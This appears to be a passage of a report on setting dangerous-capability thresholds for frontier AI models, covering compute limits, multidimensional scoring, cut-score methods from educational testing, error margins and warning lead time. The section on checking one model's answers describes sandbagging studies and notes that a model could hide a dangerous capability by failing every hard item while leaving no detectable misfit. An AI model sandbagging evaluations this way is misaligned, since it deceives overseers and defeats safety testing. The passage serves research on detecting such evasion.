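Compute has the strongest scale type of the three measures. It is a count of operations, so a training run of 2 × 10²⁶ operations uses twice as much compute as one of 10²⁶, as long as both counts include the same stages of training.

Lawmakers have used training compute to set thresholds. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used for any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, argues that laws of this kind largely assume that AI advances through larger pretraining runs, while companies have been turning to other methods, such as letting a model reason for longer before it answers.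 Letting a model reason ten times as long may enable it to solve much harder problems without increasing its training compute.

Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that were among the most capable in the world, took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, and many took far less, according to Anthropic figures reported by 凤凰网. A rule that applied only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations would have missed them.

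Lowering the compute limit would help for a while. In the example year from Anthropic's policy, algorithms become three times as efficient, so after two such years a developer could get the capability of a 10²⁶-operation run from about 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations. At that rate, lawmakers would have to divide the limit by nine every two years to keep it at the same capability. They would also need to know how fast algorithms were improving, which companies tend to keep secret. Pretraining loss reflects better pretraining algorithms as well as larger runs. A METR employee, speaking personally, called it much better than compute alone for this reason, since much of the acceleration in AI research seems to come from using compute more efficiently.

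Kaplan still thinks compute may be the most important resource in AI development. A company needs it for reinforcement learning and for the experiments that lead to better algorithms, and those experiments don't count toward the training total of any single model. A company's total compute could therefore be a better guide than the size of its largest training run to how fast its models will improve, but it would do little to identify which model is dangerous. A developer has to test the model itself to find that out, and METR's time horizon evaluations alone typically take at least one to two weeks.

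## Thresholds when dangerous capability has several dimensions

A developer that tests a model for dangerous capability usually ends up with several scores. The model might be excellent at answering biology questions, mediocre at planning experiments and poor at correcting a novice's mistakes. To make one decision from these scores, the developer must either combine them into a single number or apply a rule to the whole set.

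### What a single ability score assumes

An item response model with a single ability, θ, assumes that two AI models with the same θ have the same chance of passing any item. Suppose one AI model passes 90% of biology questions and 50% of programming questions, and another does the reverse. If the test has equal numbers of equally difficult questions of each kind, both get the same θ, and the item response model predicts that each will pass 70% of both kinds, which is off by 20 percentage points for each AI model on each kind of question.

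Factor analysis can detect this from the correlations between tests. If a single ability, or factor, explains all the correlations, then the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings, where a test's loading is its own correlation with the factor. For any four tests A, B, C and D, it follows that

r_AB × r_CD = r_AC × r_BD

because both sides equal the product of all four loadings. Now let A and B be biology tests and C and D programming tests. If tests of the same kind correlate at 0.8 and tests of different kinds at 0.3, the left side is 0.64 and the right side is 0.09, so one factor can't explain the results. Real correlations never match exactly, so researchers also need to know when a mismatch is too large to be chance. In parallel analysis, they compare the size of each factor with the factors they find in random data of the same shape, and keep only those that are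 larger.

Multidimensional item response models work with individual answers instead. With two abilities, the two-parameter formula becomes

P = 1 / (1 + e^−[a₁(θ₁ − b₁) + a₂(θ₂ − b₂)])

where a₁ and a₂ are the item's discriminations on the two abilities. Researchers fit versions with one, two or more abilities and check which best predicts answers they left out of the fit. In this formula, a surplus of one ability makes up for a shortage of the other. If both discriminations are 1 and both difficulties are 0, a model with abilities of 2 and −2 passes half the time, just like a model with 0 and 0. That is plausible for a question that a model can answer either from memory or by reasoning, but not for a task that requires both.

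### How many dimensions benchmarks have

Safety benchmarks measure more than one thing. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that one factor explained 47% of the variation in models' estimated abilities on eight benchmarks, two explained 69%, and three explained 77%. They named the three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, though one version of parallel analysis supported only two. Abilities on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which both reward refusing harmful requests, correlated at 0.89. Both correlated strongly and negatively with abilities on OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless requests that look harmful. A model can raise its average safety score by refusing more requests of every kind, because more of the benchmarks reward refusal than penalize it.

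Even one benchmark can measure several abilities. Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, analyzed the answers of 81 models to 398 HarmBench items. They compared formulas by the probability each gave to answers left out of the fit. The geometric mean of these probabilities was 72% for the best formula with a single ability, and 77% for a formula with separate abilities for direct requests, requests inside a longer scenario, and requests for copyrighted text. The copyright items differed most from the others, probably because reproducing a text depends on whether the model has memorized it. Without them, using separate abilities raised the mean by only about one percentage point.

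Benchmarks of what models can do come much closer to having a single dimension than these results on how models behave. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), one factor explained 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories.

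There is some evidence of a second dimension. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that the main component of its benchmark data captures about half the variance, and that a second component is borderline significant. Models score high on this second component if they are good at agentic tasks, such as operating a computer, but relatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics. The essay calls it "Claudiness" because Anthropic's Claude models had the five highest scores on it.

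The essay gives two possible reasons why one dimension explains so much. One underlying ability may improve a model at everything, or the skills may be unrelated and developers work on all of them at once because customers want them all. Existing scores look much the same either way, but the difference matters for thresholds. A general capability index gives some warning of every danger if there is one underlying ability, but if the skills are unrelated, a developer could make a model much better at biology without moving the index much.

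Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the dominant factor is often little more than a proxy for model size. For example, if biology and programming skills are related only because both grow with size, and size accounts for 80% of the variation in each, they correlate at 0.8 across all models but at 0 among models of the same size. Kearns therefore combined factor analysis with scaling laws, which predict performance from size. In the combined model, size influences several capabilities, which produce the benchmark scores with some measurement error. When Kearns applied it to results from a public leaderboard of open models, the dominant factor disappeared, and the estimated capabilities predicted scores on unseen benchmarks better than a method based on scaling laws alone did.

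This makes me doubt that a developer can learn much about its next model from a high correlation across several years of models. A threshold decision usually concerns the newest models, which are similar in size and release date, and the correlations are likely to be weakest among such models.

A single scale is even harder to defend when people are compared with AI models. Most people do almost perfectly on abstract visual puzzles and little better than chance on graduate-level science questions, while many AI models do the opposite. In August 2026, researchers extended the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) to four axes: abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic tasks, and older question-answering tests. They also included groups of people as test takers, from average adults to committees of experts. The best models scored above every human group on the science axis but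 below the experts on puzzles.

The four-axis version predicted left-out scores much better than a single index did. But the researchers had only 6% of the possible scores, and repeated fits gave different axes until the researchers added assumptions, such as that experts are at least as good as generalists at every skill. Even then, four of the ten fits placed the human groups differently, mainly on agentic tasks. A developer that used these axes for a threshold could get a different answer depending on which fit it chose.

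### FUSE

In *FUSE*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose a profile designed for dangerous capability and apply it to 12 commercial models in the chemical and biological domain.

| Entry | What it measures | Unit | More dangerous if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Ability on 3,773 multiple-choice science questions | Logits | Higher |
| Defense | How well the model's safeguards hold up over a conversation | Rubric points, 0 to 100 | Lower |
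| Non-compliance | Share of harmful requests that get no compliant answer | Proportion | Lower |
| Severity | How usable the content is when the model does comply | Rubric points, 0 to 100 | Higher |

The knowledge estimate uses the Rasch formula with a guessing floor of 0.25. An AI judge awards the rubric points. Jin and colleagues call the entries "incommensurable" and say users should compare them one by one and never add them.

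Combining each profile into any single total would lose information. Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek-V3 were only 0.01 logits apart in knowledge but scored 90 and 60 in defense. Across the 12 models, the correlations between knowledge, defense and severity ranged from 0.33 to 0.56. With so few models, the true correlations could be close to zero or very strong, so this is weak evidence that the three measure separate things.

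Jin and colleagues define "expected harm" as the share of requests with which a model complies, multiplied by the average severity of its answers. GPT-3.5 Turbo complied every time and its answers had an average severity of 69.6, so its expected harm was 69.6. DeepSeek-V4-Pro complied 89.5% of the time with an average severity of 77.1, for an expected harm of 69.0. But the zero of the severity scale is a convention. Subtracting 60 from every severity score would change the results to 9.6 and 15.3, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro would rank as the more harmful model. The researchers acknowledge that the product is a true expectation only if rubric points are proportional to severity.

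The rubric scores also depend on the judge. On a sample of 50 conversations, the AI judge rated defense 24 points higher than three human experts did on average. The gap was 17 points for conversations the judge labeled safe and 40 for those it labeled unsafe, so a developer can't convert a cut score from the experts' scale to the judge's by adding a constant. Jin and colleagues use the judge only to rank models. A cut score requires only a ranking, but a developer would have to set it on the judge's own scale, using examples that experts had already classified. The judge's rankings also matched the experts' imperfectly, with correlations of 0.78 for defense and 0.63 for severity.

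The knowledge score is weak in a different way because only 304 of its questions concern specifically hazardous topics. The rest cover general science that an attacker would need first. Scoring the models on those 304 questions alone gave a similar ranking (a correlation of 0.93), although DeepSeek-V4-Pro narrowly replaced GPT-5.5 at the top.

A safety framework would also have to divide the profile differently. Jin and colleagues count all four entries as dangerous capability, but most frameworks define a capability threshold by what a model could do without safeguards, and defense and non-compliance measure the safeguards. Three of the Claude models returned nothing in 68–79% of conversation turns, apparently because a filter outside the model had blocked the reply. The company could change that filter without changing the model. Knowledge and severity are therefore the better candidates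 for a capability threshold, and defense and non-compliance belong in the later decision about whether the model is fit to deploy.

### Any score, all scores, or a weighted sum

Suppose a developer measures two dangerous abilities in logits. A specialist model scores (2, 0) and an all-rounder scores (1.2, 1.2). The table shows three possible rules, and what happens if the developer halves the unit on the first axis, which doubles every number on it.

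| Rule | Specialist | All-rounder | After doubling the first axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any score is at least 1.5 | Crosses | Does not cross | No change, if the first cut becomes 3 |
| All scores are at least 1 | Does not cross | Crosses | No change, if the first cut becomes 2 |
| The sum is at least 2.2 | Does not cross (2.0) | Crosses (2.4) | The specialist now has the higher sum, 4.0 to 3.6 |

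Separate cuts still work after the change because the developer can rescale each one along with its axis. Changing the cut on the sum doesn't help because, after the doubling, the specialist reaches any cut that the all-rounder reaches. The developer would have to halve the weight on the first axis instead. A weighted sum can therefore be meaningful in the technical sense only if its weights change with the units. Equal weights are no more neutral than any others, because choosing them means treating one unit of the first ability as worth one unit of the second.

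Adding scores also requires each axis to have equal intervals. Squaring the scores on both axes would again put the specialist ahead, 4 to 2.9, and no weights could restore the original order for every pair of profiles. The "any" and "all" rules use only the order of the scores on each axis.

The right rule depends on how the abilities contribute to harm. If each one opens a separate route to catastrophe, the developer should act when any score is above its threshold, because a model that can run a devastating cyberattack is dangerous even if it is bad at biology. Frameworks already treat their separate categories this way. However, this rule produces more false alarms. With five independent tests, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 23%.

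The all rule suits a harm that requires several abilities together, if the attacker can supply none of them. A novice who needs a model to choose a method, plan the work and correct mistakes will fail if the model can do only two of these. But this rule makes missed dangers more likely. If a model has all three abilities and each test has an independent 90% chance of detecting its ability, the developer will miss the danger 27% of the time. The rule is also wrong for an expert who needs help only with planning, because a model above the planning cut is enough.

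A weighted sum is appropriate when one ability can replace another and both contribute to the same measurable result. In automated AI research, for example, a model might save time on both programming and data analysis. A model that saves 200 hours on one and none on the other contributes less than a model that saves 120 hours on each. Hours give the sum a common unit if an hour saved on either task speeds up the research equally. Scores on two different ability dimensions don't have a common unit, even when both are reported in logits.

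A developer can combine the any and all rules by listing the routes to harm and, for each one, the kind of attacker and the abilities that attacker would need from a model. A model crosses the threshold if it is over the cut for every ability listed for at least one route. The novice's route would have three cuts and the expert's only one. Making the list takes judgment, but outsiders can criticize it more easily than a set of weights.

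### Items that are harder for one group

All three rules assume that a score means the same thing for every test taker. An item violates this assumption if test takers of equal ability from two groups have different chances of passing it, which psychometricians call differential item functioning. A difference in the groups' average scores does not by itself show differential item functioning, because one group may be more able.

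In *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning*, Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues compared 931 high-school students with six chatbots on a 22-question chemistry test. For each question, they predicted success from the test taker's score on the other questions, then checked whether knowing if the test taker was a student or a chatbot improved the prediction. They flagged ten questions, four favoring chatbots and six favoring students, though one of the six was unreliable. The groups' overall success rates were similar, but on a question about diluting solutions, the chatbots were right 92% of the time and the students 43%. On one about gas volumes, the figures were 37% and 78%. The chatbots tended to do worse on questions with diagrams, subtle wording or long calculations.

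This is a problem for any cut score that a developer takes from human performance. A model with the same total as a human expert may lack some of the expert's skills and make up the points elsewhere. The developer should at least check that the model and the expert do about equally well on the items closest to the danger.

Differential functioning can be a sign that a test has several dimensions. When Stewart and colleagues matched OpenAI and Anthropic models on their overall HarmBench ability, 13 items functioned differently for the two companies. When they matched the models separately on direct, scenario and copyright items, only one item did. The overall score probably mixed several abilities, but matching on separate scores could also have hidden real differences between the companies.

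Leaked test questions are another case, because they become easier for the models that have seen them. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, compared models' accuracy on original questions and on paraphrases, since a model that has memorized a question should do better on the original wording. Models deliberately trained on the test questions gained 19 percentage points on the originals, after a correction for differences in difficulty. The 47 public models ranked almost identically on the two versions, with a correlation of 0.997.

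That is reassuring for a leaderboard but not for a cut score. If leaks raise every model's score by five points, the ranking stays the same, but a model that would have scored 47% without them crosses a cut of 50%. Leaks can also make a cut too high. If the developer set it just above the inflated scores of older models it considered safe, a new model that had not seen the questions could be more capable than those models and still score below the cut. Paraphrasing the questions also fails if the paraphrases have leaked. Xiao and Cheng's comparison missed models trained on the paraphrases, and only newly written questions exposed the problem.

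### Checking one model's answers

Person-fit statistics test whether a single model's pattern of answers is plausible given its total score. The simplest one counts Guttman errors, which are pairs of items where the model fails the easier item and passes the harder one. On five items in order of difficulty, a model that passes only the three easiest makes no errors, while one that passes only the three hardest makes six, because each of its two failures pairs with three passes on harder items. Both models get the same Rasch ability estimate, but the second result should make a developer suspicious.

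Strugatski and Alexandron (2024), in *Applying Item Response Theory to Distinguish Between Human and Generative AI Responses*, found that three chatbots made significantly more Guttman errors than people on both a chemistry test and a university entrance exam. The order of difficulty came mostly from human results, so an odd pattern of answers can mean that the items have a different order of difficulty for AI, rather than that a particular model has cheated. A developer should therefore compare a new model with other AI models.

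Fonseca Rivera and colleagues did this to test for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately behaves differently under evaluation. They instructed models to be as cautious as possible, either on every HarmBench item or only on some. Their person-fit statistic compares the probability of a model's answers with what is normal at its estimated ability. With the cutoff set to flag 10% of ordinary models, it flagged at least 90% of the selectively cautious models but only 35% of the uniformly cautious ones, because uniform caution looks like an ordinary pattern at a different level of ability. Comparing each model's ability with an earlier estimate flagged 84% of the uniformly cautious models, and the two checks together flagged at least 94% of each kind.

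For a new model, the developer has no earlier estimate. A model could also hide a dangerous capability by answering the easy items correctly and failing all the hard ones. Its responses would contain no Guttman errors and would be indistinguishable from those of a weaker model. A poor fit is a good reason to distrust a score, but even when the fit is good, the developer should accept a low score only after thorough elicitation.

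## Choosing where the cut falls

A scale ranks models by ability and may show how far apart they are, but even an accurate measurement doesn't establish what level of ability calls for new safeguards. Someone has to choose that level, called the cut score, and justify it. Schools and licensing boards have faced this problem for decades, and AI developers can use their methods and arguments.

### How examiners set a passing score

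Zieky and Perie describe the main methods of setting cut scores in *A Primer on Setting Cut Scores on Tests of Educational Achievement*, written for the testing organization ETS. In the Angoff method, judges picture a borderline test taker, someone who only just deserves to pass. For each question, every judge estimates how many of 100 such people would answer correctly. The judges with the highest and lowest estimates explain their reasons, and any judge may then revise. The organizers convert each judge's estimates to proportions and add them up, so estimates of 90, 60 and 30 on a three-question test give a cut score of 0.9 + 0.6 + 0.3 = 1.8 questions. The final cut score is the mean or median across judges.

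The bookmark method uses an item response model to arrange the questions from easiest to hardest. Each judge reads them in that order and bookmarks the first one that a borderline test taker would have less than a set chance, usually 67%, of answering correctly. The judges compare bookmarks, look at how many real test takers would pass, and may move their bookmarks. The organizers convert each bookmark into an ability level and usually take the median as the cut.

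The contrasting-groups method uses real test takers instead of imaginary ones. Judges who know the test takers' work, but not their scores, sort them into qualified and unqualified groups. The organizers calculate the share of test takers at each score who are qualified, smooth out chance variation, and set the cut at the score where that share reaches 50%. If passing an unqualified person is twice as bad as failing a qualified one, they use a share of 67% instead.

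Zieky and Perie think the contrasting-groups method has the strongest theoretical basis, but it is the hardest to apply to AI. They suggest at least 100 test takers in each group. Before any model crosses the threshold, a developer has no dangerous models for one of the groups, and even afterward it has only a few. It also probably classified those few using the same tests it now wants to set a cut score for.

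The other two methods only require judges to imagine a borderline case. This is also their weakness, because a biologist may never have seen a model that can only just help a novice make a weapon, whereas a teacher has met many borderline students.

### The charge of arbitrariness

Different methods can give very different cuts. *Standards and Criteria* (Glass, 1976) describes an experiment in which eight judges used two methods to set a passing score for the same professional exam. The passing score was 69% correct with one method and 46% with the other. Glass estimated that about 7% of candidates would pass under the first standard and 63% under the second.

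In an essay that became a journal article in 1978, Glass concluded that every known method of choosing a cut was either openly arbitrary or rested on arbitrary premises. He called the choice "judgmental, capricious, and essentially unexamined".

One objection to percentage cuts is that they mean little unless you know how hard the questions are. Two items on a reading test asked second-graders to pick out a word spelled with "ir". When the word was "girl", 88% succeeded, but only 56% did when it was "firm". A standard of eight out of ten would therefore be lenient on a test made of items like "girl" and strict on one made of items like "firm". A 70% cut on a test of laboratory protocols has the same problem.

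Glass also doubted that a minimum level of competence exists. Toxicologists once looked for the "minimal lethal dose" of each poison. They gave up because no dose kills all the animals of a species while a slightly smaller one kills none. Dangerous capabilities may be similar, with harm becoming gradually more likely as ability rises.

The most common reply came from the education researcher James Popham, who argued that a standard can depend on judgment without being capricious. In *Standard Setting Issues and Methods*, Shepard traces the dispute to two meanings of "arbitrary", only one of which implies a thoughtless choice. Shepard accepts the distinction but adds that a careful procedure doesn't refute Glass, because people just above and just below the cut are still almost indistinguishable. According to *Module 18 Standard setting I Traditional Methods* (2025), more and more measurement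 specialists stopped treating the cut as an unknown quantity for judges to estimate. Zieky and Perie likewise say that even perfect judges with a perfect method would have no "true" cut score to find.

Other critics replied that flawed standards are better than none. Shepard thinks this holds only if someone will make a pass-or-fail decision anyway, and if the benefits of having a standard outweigh the harm from its errors. AI developers meet the first condition, since they have to release each model either with new safeguards or without them. Without a cut score, they would still make that decision but be less accountable for it. Glass's objections therefore give them good reason to examine a cut score closely but little reason to do without one.

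Glass preferred to judge whether performance had improved or declined, but conceded that someone must still decide how much change is enough. Anthropic's threshold for automated research has the same problem, since the company still has to justify requiring a doubling.

Checking a cut against data before adopting it can at least prevent surprises. In 1975 a Florida school district replaced its single IQ cut for special education with a combination of several cuts. So many pupils moved into regular classes that the district returned to the old rule after a chaotic month. An AI developer could avoid a similar surprise by applying a proposed cut to its past models. If the cut would have flagged a model that the developer still considers harmless, the judges should either explain why or move the cut.

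### The probability inside a bookmark

The bookmark method contains a second judgment that is easy to overlook, which is how likely success must be. Under the Rasch formula, a test taker passes an item of difficulty b with probability p if their ability is

θ = b + ln(p / (1 − p))

The last term is 0 at 50%, 0.71 at 67% and 1.39 at 80%. *A Rasch-Informed Standard Setting Procedure* (Baghaei, 2009) gives an example in which the items at the boundary between two levels have a difficulty of 0.68. The table applies this example to three imaginary models with abilities of 1.0, 1.5 and 2.2.

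| Required chance of passing | Added to the item's difficulty | Cut score | Models that cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0.68 | All three |
| 67% | 0.71 | 1.39 | Those at 1.5 and 2.2 |
| 80% | 1.39 | 2.07 | Only the one at 2.2 |

In principle, judges told to use a probability of 80% instead of 67% could keep the cut the same by putting their bookmarks on items that are 0.68 logits easier. *The Choice of Response Probability in Bookmark Standard Setting* tested whether judges do this by randomly assigning experts to one probability or the other. The two groups produced substantially different cut scores.

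If items differ in discrimination, the chosen response probability can change which item counts as harder. Suppose one item has a difficulty of 0 and a discrimination of 0.5, and another has a difficulty of 1 and a discrimination of 2. To pass half the time, a test taker needs an ability of 0 on the first item and 1 on the second. To pass 80% of the time, the test taker needs 2.77 on the first and 1.69 on the second, so judges using 80% would see the items in the opposite order from judges using 50%.

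The choice of response probability affected a 1992 survey of literacy among American adults, which placed each task at the score where people had an 80% chance of success (Kolstad, *Literacy Levels and the 80 Percent Response Probability Convention*). The survey put many adults in the lowest two of its five levels, although most of them said they could read and write English well. *Measuring Literacy* (National Research Council, 2005) reports that the task of writing a letter about a billing error was placed at 280 points, in Level 3. It would have been in Level 2 with a响 response probability of 67% (264 points) or 50% (246 points).

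The American assessment of schoolchildren had meanwhile changed its own convention from 80% to 65%. Kolstad quotes an internal memo in which the assessment's technical director called the new figure "arbitrary" but said the staff had chosen it after careful consideration.

The National Research Council notes that a licensing exam calls for a high probability of success, because the public wants to be confident that license holders have mastered the skills. For dangerous capabilities, the same reasoning favors a low one. A developer that required 80% would not declare the threshold crossed until the model succeeded four times out of five.

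The threat can suggest which success rate to use for the cut. If an attacker can make ten independent attempts at a task and needs only one success, a model that passes 6.7% of the time gives the attacker an even chance. The cut would then be 2.6 logits below the item's difficulty. Time horizons also require choosing a success rate, since GPT-5 would be over a one-hour cut at 50% success but under it at 80%.

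### Reference points for dangerous capabilities

A developer can base its cut on expert performance, the help novices get from a model, an acceptable level of risk, or an earlier model.

According to the Frontier Model Forum, developers can use expert performance to rule out danger. If a novice using the model does much worse than an expert on key tasks, lack of skill probably still holds the novice back. This assumes that the risk becomes unacceptable only near expert level, which may be false if attackers can try many times.

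Exceeding an expert baseline is also weak evidence that a model can replace experts. Claude Mythos Preview, for example, passed the mark for 40 hours of expert work on Anthropic's chip-code test, but the company did not think it was close to replacing its researchers. The baseline depends on whom the testers recruit, how much time and money they offer, and whether the experts can use the internet.

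**Novices.** A controlled study of how much a model helps novices is closer to the harm, but it rarely gives a precise answer. If a developer had set its cut at a doubling of novices' success rate, the 2026 trial by Hong and colleagues would have been too small to show whether mid-2025 models had crossed it. Success rates in the trial were 5.2% with AI and 6.6% without it. Researchers would need about 320 people in each group, roughly four times as many as took part, to have an 80% chance of detecting a true doubling from 6.6%. The Forum also points out that such studies give participants a laboratory, materials and a clear goal, which real attackers would have to arrange for themselves.

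Even a precise ratio is hard to interpret. Doubling a success rate of 0.1% adds one success in 1,000 attempts, while doubling a rate of 5% adds 50. The ratio also depends on which tools the control group may use. In June 2025, the Frontier Model Forum reported that Anthropic measured pre-safeguard risk against a fixed 2023 baseline, while Microsoft compared models with the tools then available, including AI models that anyone could download. Small increases over available tools can add up, which the Forum calls "risk creep". If each new model raises novices' success rate by 20% over the tools already available, no single model doubles it, but four in a row do (1.2⁴ = 2.07).

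**Risk.** A developer can also derive a capability threshold from the amount of risk that society will accept. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) collects examples of such limits from other industries. In American aviation, the chance of a failure that prevents safe flight should be no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. The British nuclear regulator considers a risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

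Suppose a regulator lets a model add at most 1 in 1,000 to the yearly chance of a successful biological attack. Analysts expect two groups a year to attempt one with the model's help, and give each group a 5% chance of overcoming every obstacle other than making the weapon. The model may then raise a group's chance of making the weapon by at most 1 percentage point, because 2 × 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.001. The developer would set the cut at the ability level where it expects the model to raise that chance by 1 percentage point.

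With twenty such groups instead of two, the limit would be 0.1 percentage points. At low success rates, a tenfold difference is about 2.3 logits, more than the difference between requiring 50% and 80% in the bookmark method. Because risk estimates are still so unreliable, Koessler and colleagues recommend using them to help set capability thresholds, then relying mainly on those thresholds to make decisions.

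In 2026, Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues worked through one part of such a calculation, using failed tests to support a 1% limit on an attacker's chance of success. The limit held for either 169 attempts or only 10, depending on whether failures erased the attacker's progress. How to choose the 1% is a separate question.

**Earlier models.** The method that takes the least work is to compare a new model with one that the developer has already judged safe, but the reference can drift. In September 2026, Claude Mythos 5 scored 159.5 on Anthropic's capability index, Claude Opus 5 scored 160.7 and Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 162.0. A hypothetical rule might exempt a model from further tests if it scores no more than two points above the reference. If Mythos 5 is the permanent reference, Mythos 5.1 is 2.5 points higher and needs the tests. But if each exempted model becomes the next reference, Opus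 5 and Mythos 5.1 are both exempt, and so is every later model that scores no more than two points above the one before it.

Comparing a model with an earlier one also carries over any mistake about the earlier model, and it can miss new kinds of ability. For example, the Forum suggests that a model with a new way of helping in the laboratory could need thorough testing even if its general benchmark scores are unremarkable. Glass similarly objected to borrowing a cut from another exam, because somebody had to justify that exam's cut first.

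Of these methods, only a risk calculation includes an explicit limit on acceptable harm. It is therefore the best justification for a cut, even when its numbers are too uncertain to set the cut precisely. A developer could use it to choose a plausible range, then use uplift studies and expert baselines to find which test scores correspond to that range.

### Acting before the estimate reaches the cut

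Once a developer has chosen a cut, it still knows each model's ability only approximately. It can miss a real crossing, or it can raise a false alarm. Suppose a miss costs M, a false alarm costs F, and the model has crossed with probability q. The average cost of declaring a crossing is (1 − q) × F, and the average cost of not declaring one is q × M. Declaring is therefore cheaper when

q > F / (F + M)

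If a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, the developer should declare a crossing once its probability exceeds 5%. Examiners who set the passing score at the point where 67% of test takers with that score are qualified use the same rule with a different ratio.

To turn the 5% into a test result, suppose the error in the ability estimate follows a bell curve with a standard error of 0.5 logits, and the developer has no other information. The true ability then has a 5% chance of being above the cut when the estimate is 1.645 standard errors below it, which is 1.645 × 0.5 = 0.82 logits. With a cut of 2, the developer should therefore act once the estimate reaches 2 − 0.82 = 1.18.

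| Cost of a miss relative to a false alarm | Act when the probability exceeds | Margin if the standard error is 0.5 | Margin if it is 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 25% | 0.34 | 0.67 |
| 9 | 10% | 0.64 | 1.28 |
| 19 | 5% | 0.82 | 1.64 |
| 99 | 1% | 1.16 | 2.33 |

A developer with a less precise test has to act earlier, which gives it a reason to improve the test. Halving the standard error halves the margin but requires four times as many equally informative items. The margin of 0.82 applies only to the logit scale, while the 5% rule works on any increasing rescaling of that scale.

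The bell curve covers only the chance variation in test results. If the testers also usually underestimate the model's ability by 0.3 logits because they fail to bring all of it out, the developer should act 1.12 logits below the cut. Uncertainty about where danger begins widens the margin further. If its standard error is also 0.5 logits and it is independent of the test error, the combined standard error is √(0.5² + 0.5²) = 0.71, and the margin is 1.16 logits before adding the 0.3 for underestimation.

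Prior beliefs about a model's ability can shrink the safety margin. Suppose that before testing, the developer expected the model's ability to be 1 logit below the cut, with a standard deviation of 0.5. Combining this belief with the test result shrinks the margin from 0.82 to 0.16. The smaller margin is correct if the belief rests on good evidence, such as results from closely related models. But an optimistic developer without such evidence could remove most of its safety margin this way, so developers should publish the margin both with and without the prior.

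The rule also treats all misses as equally serious, although a model slightly above the cut is hardly more dangerous than one slightly below it. If harm rises gradually with ability, a developer could instead compare the expected harm at each level with the cost of the safeguards. This would be more accurate in principle, but it depends directly on the risk estimates that Koessler and colleagues consider too unreliable.

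### Who sets the cost ratio

Glass anticipated this use of decision theory and objected that it only moves the arbitrary choice into the weights given to each kind of error. That is true, but the weights are easier to discuss. Most people can't interpret a cut of 1.18 logits, but anyone can have an opinion on whether missing a dangerous model is 19 times as bad as restricting a harmless one.

Where the cut falls depends on whose losses are counted. Suppose that for society as a whole, the loss from a miss is 19 times the loss from a false alarm, but the developer bears all of the loss from a false alarm and only a tenth of the loss from a miss. The developer's own ratio is then 1.9, so it would wait until the probability of a crossing reached 34%, and its margin would be 0.20 logits instead of 0.82. But developers do not bear all the losses from false alarms. Medical researchers and other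 users also lose out when a company withholds a harmless model, so the public would not want an unlimited ratio either.

The appropriate ratio also depends on what a declaration leads to. The Forum says that missing a harmful capability is worse than running unnecessary tests, and that developers may therefore test more models than they need to. A false alarm is much worse if it delays a release, so the same developer could reasonably use a ratio of 99 for ordering more tests and a lower one for withholding a model.

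Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate actors to decide how much risk is acceptable, because the decision requires weighing harms against benefits and the cost of safeguards. The Forum, although it represents the developers, also says the decision needs public discussion. In school testing, subject experts propose a cut, and policymakers adjust it according to which error they consider worse. A similar division could work for AI, with specialists estimating where a capability becomes dangerous and how accurate the tests are, and a public authority deciding how much worse one error is than the other.

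Zieky and Perie describe a simple way to find the ratio, which would also work here. Decision makers imagine 100 models with identical test results, a known number of which are dangerous, and choose between restricting all of them and restricting none. The number of dangerous models then changes until they can't decide. If they stop at 5, they are treating one miss as being as bad as 19 false alarms, because the other 95 models are harmless. If a company's board stops at 20 and a regulator at 5, their ratios are 4 and 19, and more testing won't settle that disagreement.

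## How much warning a threshold gives

A margin for measurement error helps a developer recognize that a model has probably crossed a threshold, but it does not give the developer time to prepare. Even with perfect measurements, a developer that starts building safeguards on the day of the crossing will finish them too late. Lead time is the time between a warning and the moment the dangerous capability is present. The Frontier Model Forum gives the need for lead time as a reason to set thresholds in advance, since safeguards against biological and cyber risks may take a lot of time and money. Lead time can also be negative, as when a model becomes able to carry out an attack in March and its developer finds out in May, a lead time of minus two months.

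### What shortens lead time

Suppose a developer sets an alert level, a lower cut score that triggers preparation, 2 logits below the capability threshold. If ability rises by 1 logit every six months, the alert should come 12 months before ability reaches the threshold, but in practice it will come later and leave less time to prepare.

If the developer tests every three months, the warning can come up to three months late, because a model might reach the alert level the day after a test. Imperfect elicitation adds to the delay. If attackers can get 0.3 logits more out of the model than the testers did, the warning comes another 1.8 months late. OpenAI's framework, as quoted in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, treats the result of any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do.

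A model can also improve after its test, because the developer trains it further or users find better tools for it. In the example, an improvement of 0.5 logits after the test would shorten the warning by three months. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) describes how such an improvement misled people about Claude Mythos Preview. An early internal version was about as good as OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at cyber tasks, and some outsiders who saw its results concluded that the model was nothing special. The version that Anthropic gave to selected companies in April 2026 was much stronger.

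In the worst case, these delays leave 12 − 3 − 1.8 − 3 = 4.2 months to build safeguards.

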